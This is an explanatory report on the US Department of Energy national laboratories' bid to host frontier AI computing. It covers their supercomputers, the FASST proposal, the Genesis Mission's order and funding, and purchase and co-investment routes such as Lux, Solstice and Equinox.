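# The US national laboratories' bid to host frontier AI computing

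## What the national laboratories have and what they are bidding for

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) funds and oversees 17 national laboratories, the oldest of which grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Their staff work on physics, materials, energy and nuclear weapons, and they run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Since 2024 DOE has tried to use these resources to take a leading role in artificial intelligence, first with a proposal called FASST and then with the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme created by executive order in November 2025. Whether it can succeed depends partly on money and politics, and partly on hardware. DOE built its supercomputers for scientific simulation, and the systems that companies use to train their best AI models differ in kind and, by now, in size.

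### Government laboratories, private managers

Most of the laboratories belong to the government but have a private operator. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy*, DOE has 16 "federally funded research and development centers", a legal category for facilities that the federal government funds and a university, nonprofit or industrial firm operates. Federal employees staff the seventeenth laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

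The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the Army needed scientists quickly and hired outside organisations to recruit and manage them. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. Under an M&O contract, DOE sets the research objectives and controls security, safety and spending, while the contractor manages daily operations. DOE can replace the contractor and keep the laboratory intact. UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and UChicago Argonne runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The Argonne contract expires in September 2031, according to the DOE Office of Science's newer table.

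The contractors that run the science laboratories earn annual fees that average less than 1% of the operating budget, far too little to buy a large computer. The money has to come from Congress, through DOE, or from a company that wants something in return.

The laboratories also differ in purpose. DOE's Office of Science oversees ten, including Oak Ridge and Argonne, and much of their work is open science, meaning researchers publish the results. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so these three rely heavily on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The other four work mostly on energy technology and nuclear clean-up.

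### How a researcher gets computer time

The computing centres at Oak Ridge and Argonne are "user facilities", and outsiders do much of the work on them. The DOE Office of Science requires such facilities to consider all applicants, whatever their nationality or employer, and to allot time by the merit of the proposed work. Users who intend to publish pay nothing, while those who want to keep their results private pay the full cost. The DOE Office of Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a facility's capability must not compete with one that the private sector already offers. This condition matters more for AI than it did for simulation, because several firms sell AI computing by the hour, while few sell anything like a machine for simulating a supernova at full scale.

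Most of the computing time is awarded through a yearly competition called INCITE. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) offers up to 60% of the available node-hours on the two centres' largest machines, Frontier and Aurora. A node-hour is one hour on one server, which has four GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) on Frontier and six on Aurora. Panels of scientists, one for each discipline, review the proposals over four months, and the computing centres check that the applicants' software is ready for the machine. A second programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, makes small and medium awards, and the centres' directors have a further share for small projects and beginners.

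For 2027, INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* put the usual award at between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Frontier has 9,856 servers, so 2 million node-hours would occupy the whole machine for about eight and a half days, whereas training a leading AI model takes a whole cluster for weeks or months. There is no spare capacity to make up the difference. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reported that 143 proposals in one round requested more than 141 million node-hours across three systems, and Frontier running without a pause for a year would supply about 86 million. Because the rules divide a machine among many projects, a laboratory that wanted to train a leading model on a user facility would have to suspend those rules or get a machine that was never subject to them.

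### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan

DOE's three largest machines are exascale systems. Each can perform at least a billion billion arithmetic operations per second (one exaflop) in FP64, the 64-bit number format that scientists use for simulation.

| Machine and laboratory | Year | Main processors | Measured FP64 speed (exaflops) | Theoretical FP64 peak (exaflops) | Power draw (megawatts) | Rank, November 2026 |
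|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | 2024 | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 1.809 | 2.821 | 29.7 | 2 |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | 2022 | 39,424 AMD MI250X | 1.353 | 2.056 | 24.6 | 3 |
| Aurora, Argonne | 2025 | 63,744 Intel Data Center GPU Max | 1.012 | 1.980 | 38.7 | 4 |

The speeds and power draws come from the June 2026 list by TOP500 (2026), a project that has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by the High Performance Linpack benchmark, in which a machine solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. In November, TOP500 (2026) announced that the ten leading systems had not changed, so the June figures still hold.

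El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora held the first three places in the TOP500 ranking in 2025. In June 2026 a Chinese machine, LineShine, entered at the top with 2.198 exaflops and moved each of them down one place. It was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

These ranks need careful interpretation because the list covers only machines whose owners submit a result. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, suspects that China has several exascale machines it does not discuss, and names two with peaks of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflops. AI companies also seldom enter the clusters on which they train models, though Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five large American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's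 AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 (cited in Открытые системы, *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500*, 2026). The laboratories' second, third and fourth places therefore show where they stand among scientific supercomputers, but little about where they stand in AI.

Frontier was the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop, in June 2022. Its users come from universities, companies and other laboratories. Holmen (2025), in *Frontier*, gives the example of NASA, whose engineers cannot test a crewed Mars lander in the Martian atmosphere, so they simulate its flight. Aurora serves the same kinds of users. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora* (2024) mentions aircraft design, cosmology, climate and new materials among its uses. Researchers got access to the machine in January 2025. Aurora is the slowest of the three and draws the most power, though the comparison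 is slightly unfair because its speed was measured on 87% of the system, according to Lockwood.

El Capitan is in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, and mainly runs simulations for the nuclear stockpile on behalf of all three weapons laboratories. Outside scientists cannot apply for time on it through INCITE.

The power figures in the table are for the benchmark run, but a laboratory has to provide for more than that. Lockwood, in *El Capitan*, puts that machine's peak at 34.8 megawatts. Each of these three laboratories has thus already found some 30 or 40 megawatts for one computer.

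### Why a machine can lead in simulation and trail in AI

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits allow greater precision. FP64 uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. FP8 uses eight bits, which allow 256 patterns. FP4 uses four bits, which allow 16 patterns, so every number in a calculation has to be rounded to one of 16 values, usually multiplied by a scaling factor shared across a block of numbers.

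Simulation usually needs the long format. A program that models a detonation or a climate calculates each moment from the one before, perhaps over millions of steps, so a small rounding error at one step affects all the later ones. Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error. The program adjusts billions of numbers, the model's weights, a little at a time, and estimates each adjustment from a small sample of the data. The estimate is already noisy, so a modest rounding error mostly disappears in the noise. Engineers keep the few sensitive quantities in longer formats and do most of the multiplication in short ones.

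Short formats also need much less hardware. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so many FP8 multipliers fit in the space of one for FP64. Memory can also deliver eight FP8 numbers in the time it takes to deliver one FP64 number. Because chip area is limited, giving more of it to short formats makes a processor better for AI and, other things equal, worse for simulation.

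One GPU shows how wide the gap has become. Lux, a machine that Oak Ridge installed in 2026, uses AMD's MI355X, which the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates at 78 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in FP64 and about 5 petaflops (thousands of trillions) in FP8. The same chip is about 64 times as fast in the shorter format. Lux has a little over 4,000 of them, and its totals follow:

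| Format | Typical use | Lux's rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Simulation | 0.317 exaflops |
| FP8 | Training AI models | 20 exaflops |
| FP4 | Running finished AI models | 40 exaflops |

Lux can accurately be called a 40-exaflop machine or a third-of-an-exaflop machine, depending on the number format. An exaflop figure is nearly useless without its number format, and comparing one machine's FP4 figure with another's FP64 figure is misleading.

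Lux came fourteenth on the November TOP500 list, with a measured FP64 speed about a sixth of Frontier's. In shorter number formats, Lux is probably the faster machine. Frontier has reached 11.4 exaflops on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that does most of the arithmetic in shorter formats and then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy. Lux is rated at 20 exaflops in FP8, but no machine sustains its rated speed, so the comparison favors Lux. Still, Lux is at least in the same range as Frontier with about a tenth as many GPUs.

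LineShine leads the world's declared machines in FP64 but came fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark HPL-MxP, with 7.92 exaflops, behind all three of DOE's exascale systems. El Capitan led with 16.7 exaflops. Moving to mixed precision made El Capitan 9.2 times faster and LineShine only 3.6 times faster. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes the difference to LineShine's design, which uses ordinary processors throughout and has no dedicated low-precision accelerators. DOE's machines are therefore better placed for AI than their FP64 ranks suggest, but the machines just behind them on HPL-MxP are other scientific supercomputers, which are not what AI companies train on.

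### What counts as frontier scale

"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI models at a given time, whoever makes them and wherever they run. The term is unrelated to Frontier, the 2022 supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which was named before the phrase became popular.

In this report, a frontier-scale cluster is a group of linked AI processors large enough to train, within a few months, a model that matches the best of its time. The GPUs of 17 laboratories can't simply be added together, because processors in a training run exchange results constantly and need a very fast network between them. The time limit rules out a small cluster that would take five years, since its model would be obsolete when finished. The threshold also moves as the best models improve, so a cluster that qualified when DOE began planning it may no longer qualify when the last cabinet arrives. Supercomputer builders never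 faced this difficulty in this form, because a simulation that needed one exaflop in 2022 still needs the same amount.

### Hosting, sharing and owning

When DOE or a laboratory talks about bringing frontier AI computing to the laboratories, it can mean any of three arrangements, which differ in who pays and who decides what the machine is used for.

The most modest arrangement is hosting, in which a company builds, pays for and runs its own cluster on laboratory land. The laboratory contributes a site and perhaps a route to electric power. The cluster may be one of the largest AI clusters in the country, but the laboratory's scientists have no more claim on it than any other customer, unless the lease gives them one. Hosting is the cheapest way for DOE to have a very large machine on its land, but it also gives DOE the least control over the machine.

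In a sharing arrangement, known as co-investment, a company pays part of a machine's cost and receives part of its computing time. Lux is the working example. AMD put money in alongside DOE, and half of the node-hours go to the Genesis Mission. The value of a share depends on the contract. Half of the hours could mean the whole machine for half the year or half the machine all year, and the first would be more useful for training a large model.

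When the government owns a machine outright, it pays the full cost and the laboratory allocates all of the computing time. DOE owns Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan this way. It can open a machine to scientists worldwide, as at Oak Ridge and Argonne, or restrict it to classified work, as at Livermore, without any company's consent. It also bears the entire loss when the processors become outdated.

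An announcement that a laboratory "will be home to" thousands of GPUs is compatible with all three, and the number of GPUs may be the least informative part of it. A small cluster that DOE owns could do more for a laboratory's own research than a much larger one that a company owns and only houses there, though perhaps only the larger one could train a leading model.

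## Winning a mandate and money: from FASST to the Genesis Mission

A laboratory needs DOE's approval to host, share or own a machine, and a government-owned machine also needs money from Congress. The laboratories began asking for both in 2023.

### The 2023 pitch

In 2022 the laboratories held a series of workshops on what AI could do for their work, guided by DOE's Office of Science and NNSA. The workshops led to a 200-page report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). According to *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 2023), the report proposed six uses for AI. Several were fairly modest, such as "surrogate models", which imitate a slow simulation using a fraction of the computing. The most expensive was a set of foundation models for science, which are large general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots, but built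 for scientific and national security problems. The report called for a "moonshot" level of effort to create them.

The laboratories also needed a new project. The Exascale Computing Project, a $1.8 billion programme that prepared the way for Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, was about to end. DOE's advisory committee on computing warned that staff might leave for private companies because nobody knew what came next. Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne and helped organise the report, took part in a briefing for the whole Senate and told the advisory committee that the AI initiative could be "several times or more the scale" of the exascale project. He thought that only DOE and NNSA could do this work with a strong focus on science, energy and security, but that DOE was probably the wrong body to lead on regulating AI.

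The existing budget could not fund anything on that scale. Both chambers of Congress were proposing to cut DOE's computing research programme by 5%, to just over $1 billion for the year. The committee's chair, Dan Reed, said the only viable strategy was an emergency appropriation outside the normal budget process.

### FASST and the bill behind it

DOE turned the pitch into a formal proposal, FASST, which it announced in May 2024. The roadmap followed in July. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the department wrote that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology" and promised the world's most powerful integrated AI systems for science. Utility Dive listed the four parts of the plan:

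- scientific data in a form that AI models can learn from
- a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers, with the algorithms to run on them
- faster discovery across all branches of science
- changes in how DOE carries out its own missions in science, energy and security

The second part matters most here, because it committed DOE to building machines as well as making better use of the ones it had.

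Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024 to support FASST. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, a total of $12 billion, which is nearly seven times the cost of the exascale project. It would also have created a network of AI research clusters on DOE's existing infrastructure and a programme to evaluate the security risks of AI.

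Even if the DOE AI Act had passed, DOE would have needed a second law to get the money. Congress usually funds a programme in two steps. An authorising law creates the programme and sets how much Congress may spend on it, and a separate appropriations law, normally passed each year, provides the money. Programmes often receive less than their authorised amount. The DOE AI Act was an authorising bill, and it lapsed without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025. The administration that had proposed FASST left office the same month.

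Congress did provide a smaller sum that July, in a large budget law. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the law gave DOE $150 million for work towards self-improving AI models for science, mostly cleaning and preparing data, and gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its missions with AI. The total is about a ninth of what the DOE AI Act would have authorised for one year.

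### What the Genesis order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying out the mission and gives general leadership to the President's science adviser. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, to run the mission. The goal is for American research and engineering to be twice as productive, and to have twice the impact, by the mid-2030s, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025).

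Section 3 contains most of the order's provisions on computing. It requires the Secretary to set up and operate the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computers, data, models and laboratory equipment. The platform must include laboratory supercomputers and secure cloud systems "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a finished model). The order doesn't specify how large these systems must be. It refers to foundation models for particular scientific fields, which may need much less computing than a leading general-purpose model. A frontier-scale cluster would fit within this mandate, but DOE can comply without one.

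The order also emphasizes finding computers over buying them. Within 90 days the Secretary had to identify the federal and industry computing resources available to the mission, along with any partnerships or "infrastructure enhancements" that might help. Lockwood reads this as an instruction to redirect existing investments. The wording supports him, and the order is clearly less ambitious than FASST, which proposed new machines.

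The order's main deadlines, counted from the day of signature, were these:

| Deadline | Duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | DOE published 26 on 12 February; date of submission unclear |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more securely | Unclear |
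| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | Review laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | Unclear |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | DOE showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November 2026 (1 year) | Report to the President | DOE issued a public fact sheet that day; status of the report unclear |

Many entries are unclear because the order requires DOE to identify, plan and review, but not to publish the results. Gil said early in 2026 that his teams were on track (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026). *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the list of challenges was published about three weeks after the first deadline, which was set at 60 days. But the order only required DOE to send the list to the White House by then,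 and allowed a further 30 days for review, so the publication date doesn't show whether DOE met the deadline.

The 270-day deadline is easier to judge. DOE probably met it, since the order asked only that the Secretary "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, and DOE showed the platform at a summit in Washington a month early. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the video showed a gateway through which a scientist can pick an AI model and start work without waiting for a purchase. The teams had also built a single login for users from different institutions, which Oak Ridge's Gina Tourassi described as an administrative problem as well as a technical one. In June, NNSA (2026) had already presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it developed with AI, supercomputers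 and 3D printing, as a product of the mission. But a login and a model gateway can work with almost any computers, so the demonstration is weak evidence about the computers behind the platform.

Section 5 requires the Secretary to find ways to work with organisations that have advanced AI, data or computing, through cooperative research agreements, user facility partnerships or "other appropriate arrangements". The last phrase is broad enough to cover co-investment. DOE must also write standard contracts, decide who owns any inventions, and set security and vetting rules for outsiders. None of these duties has a deadline, although they will largely determine how much control a laboratory keeps over a shared machine.

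DOE quickly recruited partners, announcing agreements with two dozen organisations in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*). It then created the Genesis Mission Consortium, which slides by the Department of Energy (2026) describe as a single point of access to its members and their resources. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that the Consortium had about 40 members in July 2026 and about 70 by November. Burt (2026) gives a figure of more than 340 in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, but he seems to have counted the institutions that took part in DOE's July research awards, since his breakdown into companies, universities and laboratories matches theirs.

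The order provides no money. It makes the 270-day demonstration "subject to available appropriations", and section 7 applies the same condition to everything else. The only cost it assigns is that of publishing the order, which DOE must pay.

### Following the money

DOE and the White House have nevertheless attached some large figures to the mission.

| Date | Source of the money | Amount | What it pays for | Is it new? |
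|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Budget law | $265 million | Data preparation, AI models, NNSA's use of AI | Yes, though it predates Genesis |
| December 2025 | DOE awards | $320 million | Research, mostly at the laboratories | Partly |
| March 2026 | DOE call for proposals | $293 million | Research teams | Disputed |
| July 2026 | Commitments from more than 15 agencies | More than $5 billion | Research awards, data, facilities | Not stated |
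| By November 2026 | Company contributions | $2.5 billion | Computing, access to models, other services | Apparently, but not cash for DOE |

Adding these amounts would count some dollars twice. House Science Committee chair Brian Babin said the budget law had helped pay for some of the December awards, so the first two rows overlap. The $5 billion may include DOE awards from the rows above it.

The December package contained little computing. The item closest to computing was $40 million, split among four laboratories, for the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers. Another $30 million went to Argonne for a consortium that builds AI models for science. Lockwood also lists $79 million for SciDAC, a scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. In their 2023 report, the laboratories had named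 SciDAC among DOE's existing strengths.

The $293 million call funded research projects. Small teams could apply for less than $1 million to test an idea over six to nine months, and larger teams for awards lasting several years. More than 5,000 submissions arrived in six weeks, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). DOE selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. Selection only opens negotiations, and DOE can still withdraw, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

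FedScoop reported that the July selections accounted for $250 million. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that DOE chose 12 more of the larger projects in October, worth $159 million. Together they total $409 million, well over the original $293 million. DOE may have enlarged the call, or the figures may overlap. The winners also get access to laboratory supercomputers, so the awards add users to machines that already have more applicants than they can serve.

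The $5 billion figure is the hardest to interpret. The White House says in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) that agencies will contribute research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, but it gives no breakdown and does not say that any of the money is new. An agency could apparently count any existing grant programme that fitted one of the mission's challenges.

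The companies' $2.5 billion includes computing, but mostly on machines that the companies keep. Microsoft, for example, committed $60 million. According to Burt, $40 million of that is credits that researchers can spend on Microsoft's cloud over three years, and the rest pays for engineering and support. The credits may be very useful to a chemist who needs a large model for a month, but they do not put a cluster at a laboratory under any of the three arrangements.

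### The charge of relabelling

Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, argues that the mission began with no additional funding. He says DOE "recolored" $320 million of existing money as Genesis funding in December. As he understands the March call, DOE took $293 million from its programme offices' research budgets and then made those offices' researchers compete to get it back.

The first claim has independent support. Zhang also found that the December awards mixed new initiatives with older plans, and that DOE had opened the competition for some of the awards in 2024, more than a year before Genesis existed. The evidence on the March call is more circumstantial. DOE's official listing, *The Genesis Mission*, names the Office of Science and five other offices as joint sponsors, including those for nuclear energy, electricity and environmental clean-up. Funding from their budgets would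 explain the joint sponsorship, but they might also have joined only because the challenges fell within their fields.

Lockwood's claim about the launch is slightly too strong. In the 2025 budget law, Congress gave DOE $265 million in new money for AI, and some of it reached Genesis projects, though Congress approved it four months before the mission began.

In an interview with Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. He and Lockwood may disagree partly about what counts as diverting. If DOE renames a grant that it would have made anyway, no researcher loses funding. If it moves money out of, say, nuclear physics and offers it only to teams that use AI, some physicists do lose funding, even though DOE's total spending stays the same. The December awards look mostly like the first case.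 Lockwood's account of the March call describes the second, and comparing each office's research spending before and after the call would show whether he is right.

The wider budget makes the suspicion easy to understand. A new AI programme inside a shrinking science budget will look like a diversion of funds to people whose grants end, however DOE describes it. The administration proposed a 7% cut to the Office of Science for 2026, the year Genesis began. In April, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that the agencies leading the AI effort faced significant cuts. ESC, a coalition that campaigns for science funding, has urged Congress to reject a proposed $890 million cut to the Office of Science.

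### The 2027 budget

For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's office of AI and quantum technology, an amount closer to the scale of FASST. According to McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, DOE had created this office in a reorganisation in November 2025 and put it under Gil. The request was half the yearly sum in the DOE AI Act, and both chambers rejected it.

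In November the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft that would let DOE spend up to about $467.8 million on Genesis work across three offices. This is 39% of the request, although the comparison is inexact because the two figures cover different sets of offices. Congress has not agreed on a final bill, so DOE and the laboratories are operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, as Wilkinson reported. A stopgap generally funds existing programmes but does not let an agency start new ones, which makes it a poor basis for ordering a large computer.

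Gil compared his strategy to a table with four legs: mission, team, infrastructure and budget. The executive order supplied the mission and helped him assemble the team within months, whereas FASST's supporters had waited for a law that never passed. But a President cannot appropriate money, and a later President can revoke the order. Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that for the work to last, Congress must put more money into science and pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission. In November he was still making that case to Congress, more than three years after Stevens first did, while DOE relied on companies to pay for much of the computing.

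## Getting machines and models in: purchase, co-investment and company-built clusters

DOE announced six new supercomputers in the last week of October 2025, a month before the Genesis order: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, Solstice and Equinox at Argonne, and Mission and Vision at Los Alamos. It is acquiring Discovery, Mission and Vision through ordinary purchases. A company is helping to pay for Lux, and companies may be paying for much of Solstice and Equinox, although the terms for those two are far less clear. DOE is also offering land to firms that want to build their own data centres.

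| Route and example | Who pays | Who owns the machine | Who runs it | Who gets the time | From announcement to first users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (Frontier) | DOE | DOE | Oak Ridge | Scientists, mostly by peer review | About 4 years |
| Co-investment (Lux) | DOE and AMD | Probably DOE | Oak Ridge | Half Genesis, half paying users | About 13 months |
| Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle (Solstice, Equinox) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Genesis research, shares undisclosed | Apparently not open after 13 months |
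| Lease of DOE land | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer's customers | DOE aimed for the end of 2027 |

### Ordinary purchase

In an ordinary purchase, a laboratory publishes its technical requirements, manufacturers bid, and the winner signs a contract to deliver a machine whose processors are often still being designed. DOE agreed to pay more than $600 million for Frontier in May 2019 and about $600 million for El Capitan that August. Frontier reached an exaflop three years after the contract, and outside scientists began using it in earnest in 2023. DOE expected El Capitan in late 2022, but it did not appear on the TOP500 list until November 2024.

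Aurora took much longer. In April 2015 DOE and Intel announced a $200 million machine for Argonne that would reach 180 petaflops, less than a fifth of an exaflop, in 2018. Intel then cancelled Knights Hill, the processor the design depended on. In 2019 they announced a new contract, worth about $500 million, for an exascale machine in 2021. Intel fell behind again, this time in manufacturing a new GPU. The machine needed 10,624 blades (thin servers that slide into a cabinet), according to Shilov's *Aurora supercomputer is now fully operational, available to researchers*. Intel finished installing them in mid-2023, and researchers got general access in January 2025, nearly ten years after the first announcement.

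The contract protected DOE's money better than its timetable. Intel took a $300 million charge in 2021 that the trade press linked to Aurora, so it seems to have absorbed a good part of the loss. But Argonne's scientists still lost years they had planned to spend using the machine. A similar delay would harm an AI cluster even more, since the threshold for frontier scale keeps rising.

DOE is still using the same method for Discovery, the successor to Frontier. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025), the manufacturer HPE will deliver Discovery in 2028 with performance "far exceeding Frontier". Converge Digest puts the start of user operations in 2029, more than three years after the announcement. Part of that time will go to preparing software rather than manufacturing. Electronics360 reports that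 Oak Ridge will choose a group of research projects before the launch and help them adapt their code to the new machine.

Discovery will use AMD's MI430X, a GPU that AMD was still developing when DOE chose it. AMD promises "full native FP64 precision", which suggests that DOE's next flagship will be a simulation machine that also runs AI well. The chip is a sensible choice for Oak Ridge's existing users but a less obvious one for training a leading AI model, because training hardly uses FP64.

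Two Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, should arrive sooner. Mission will do classified work for the nuclear stockpile, and Vision will serve open research. HPE is building both around Nvidia's Vera Rubin, a platform that combines a new processor with a new GPU. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) puts their full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Los Alamos helped HPE and Nvidia design the systems and expected to receive its first Vera Rubin processor server for testing in summer 2026. The chips will be fairly new when the machines open, although neither machine was planned as a cluster for training the largest models.

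### Lux and the co-investment model

DOE presented Lux as a way to avoid these delays. In its October 2025 announcement, the department promised to cut the time it takes to set up a supercomputer "from years to months" by letting companies invest alongside it and share the computing power. Officials hoped to follow Lux with "many" similar partnerships, according to a Reuters report cited by SiliconANGLE (2025).

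The division of Lux's time is unusually easy to follow, because the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility publishes the terms. It operates the machine on DOE's behalf and offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 400 servers running all year:

3,500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 400

Lux has 504 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). Running nonstop for a year, they could supply about 4.4 million node-hours. The missing fifth of those hours presumably covers maintenance, idle time and the servers Oak Ridge sets aside for permanent services.

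The Genesis Mission gets half of the 3.5 million, the equivalent of 200 servers, or 1,600 GPUs, all year. Paying users get the other half, and AMD is one of them. It will use some of the time to develop and test its own products and will offer some to new partners, public or private. A partner must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for a six-month period. Six months have about 4,380 hours, so the minimum purchase equals 40 servers running throughout:

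175,000 ÷ 4,380 ≈ 40

Oak Ridge lets a partner use its hours on Lux at any scale, from one server to nearly the full machine, and gives the example of 400 servers for 18 days. Partners therefore get a share of Lux's hours rather than particular servers. Lux has room for very few partners, though. The half for paying partners comes to 875,000 node-hours every six months, and five minimum purchases would use it up even if AMD took nothing.

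The money is harder to trace than the time. DOE put public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion, and in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, Roach (2026) describes the pair as a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. Neither figure shows how much AMD contributed to Lux. AMD may be paying mostly by buying machine time at a rate that covers Oak Ridge's costs. If so, DOE owns the whole computer, and AMD is like a shopping centre's anchor tenant, whose promise to pay rent makes it possible to finance the building.

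Selling time to companies also brings Lux close to breaking the rule that a user facility must not compete with the private sector. Oak Ridge says that no other system offers large-scale GPU access without a long-term reservation. If this is right, Lux fills a gap in the market. Cloud companies would probably dispute the claim, which will weaken if they start renting out thousands of linked GPUs for a few weeks at a time.

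Arena Physica, which builds AI models of electromagnetic fields, is an early example of Lux's customers. In November 2026 it said it would work with AMD to train its next model on Lux, for uses such as antenna design. Its first model has 350 million parameters, hundreds or thousands of times fewer than the largest language models. According to EconoTimes, Arena has not disclosed how much computing time on Lux it will get or whether it will pay.

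Lux opened well behind schedule. DOE had promised to deploy it in early 2026. In late July, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026), AMD expected funded projects to start in October, and its own website still showed Lux under construction. Lux entered the TOP500 list in fourteenth place on 16 November, with 0.221 exaflops in FP64. Four days later, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live. Oak Ridge's computing centre, OLCF, also announced on its home page that month that Lux "is now available".

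Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, compared with the three or more years planned for Discovery. Co-investment may explain only part of the difference. Lux uses a standard HPE server and a GPU that AMD was already selling, whereas Discovery depends on a GPU that AMD had not yet finished. If Congress had provided the money, DOE could presumably have bought existing GPUs itself and received them about as quickly. AMD's contribution probably saved time mainly by reducing the appropriation DOE needed.

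The plan for Lux also changed. OLCF's *The next evolution in leadership-class artificial intelligence supercomputing systems* originally described a machine that would "leverage the Oracle Cloud Infrastructure". Oak Ridge now credits only AMD and HPE with building Lux. Researchers reach it through the laboratory's own systems and can use the same file storage as on Frontier. Oracle's departure makes Lux look more like an ordinary laboratory supercomputer with an extra group of paying users.

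### Solstice and Equinox

Argonne's two planned machines are much larger. On 28 October 2025 DOE, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs (about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux), and Equinox, with 10,000. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* promised that construction of Equinox would begin immediately and delivery would follow in 2026. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, and Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, gives the same date. The partners set no date for Solstice, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*.

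Equinox almost certainly missed its date. In June 2026 Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages". It placed both on the Argonne campus, Equinox in the existing computing building. *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, a machine-written gentic news summary of an Nvidia post from May, described Equinox as "now being stood up". The two descriptions are compatible if technicians had begun installing equipment and Argonne had not updated its website. But in November Amir's report called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so Equinox had apparently not opened by then.

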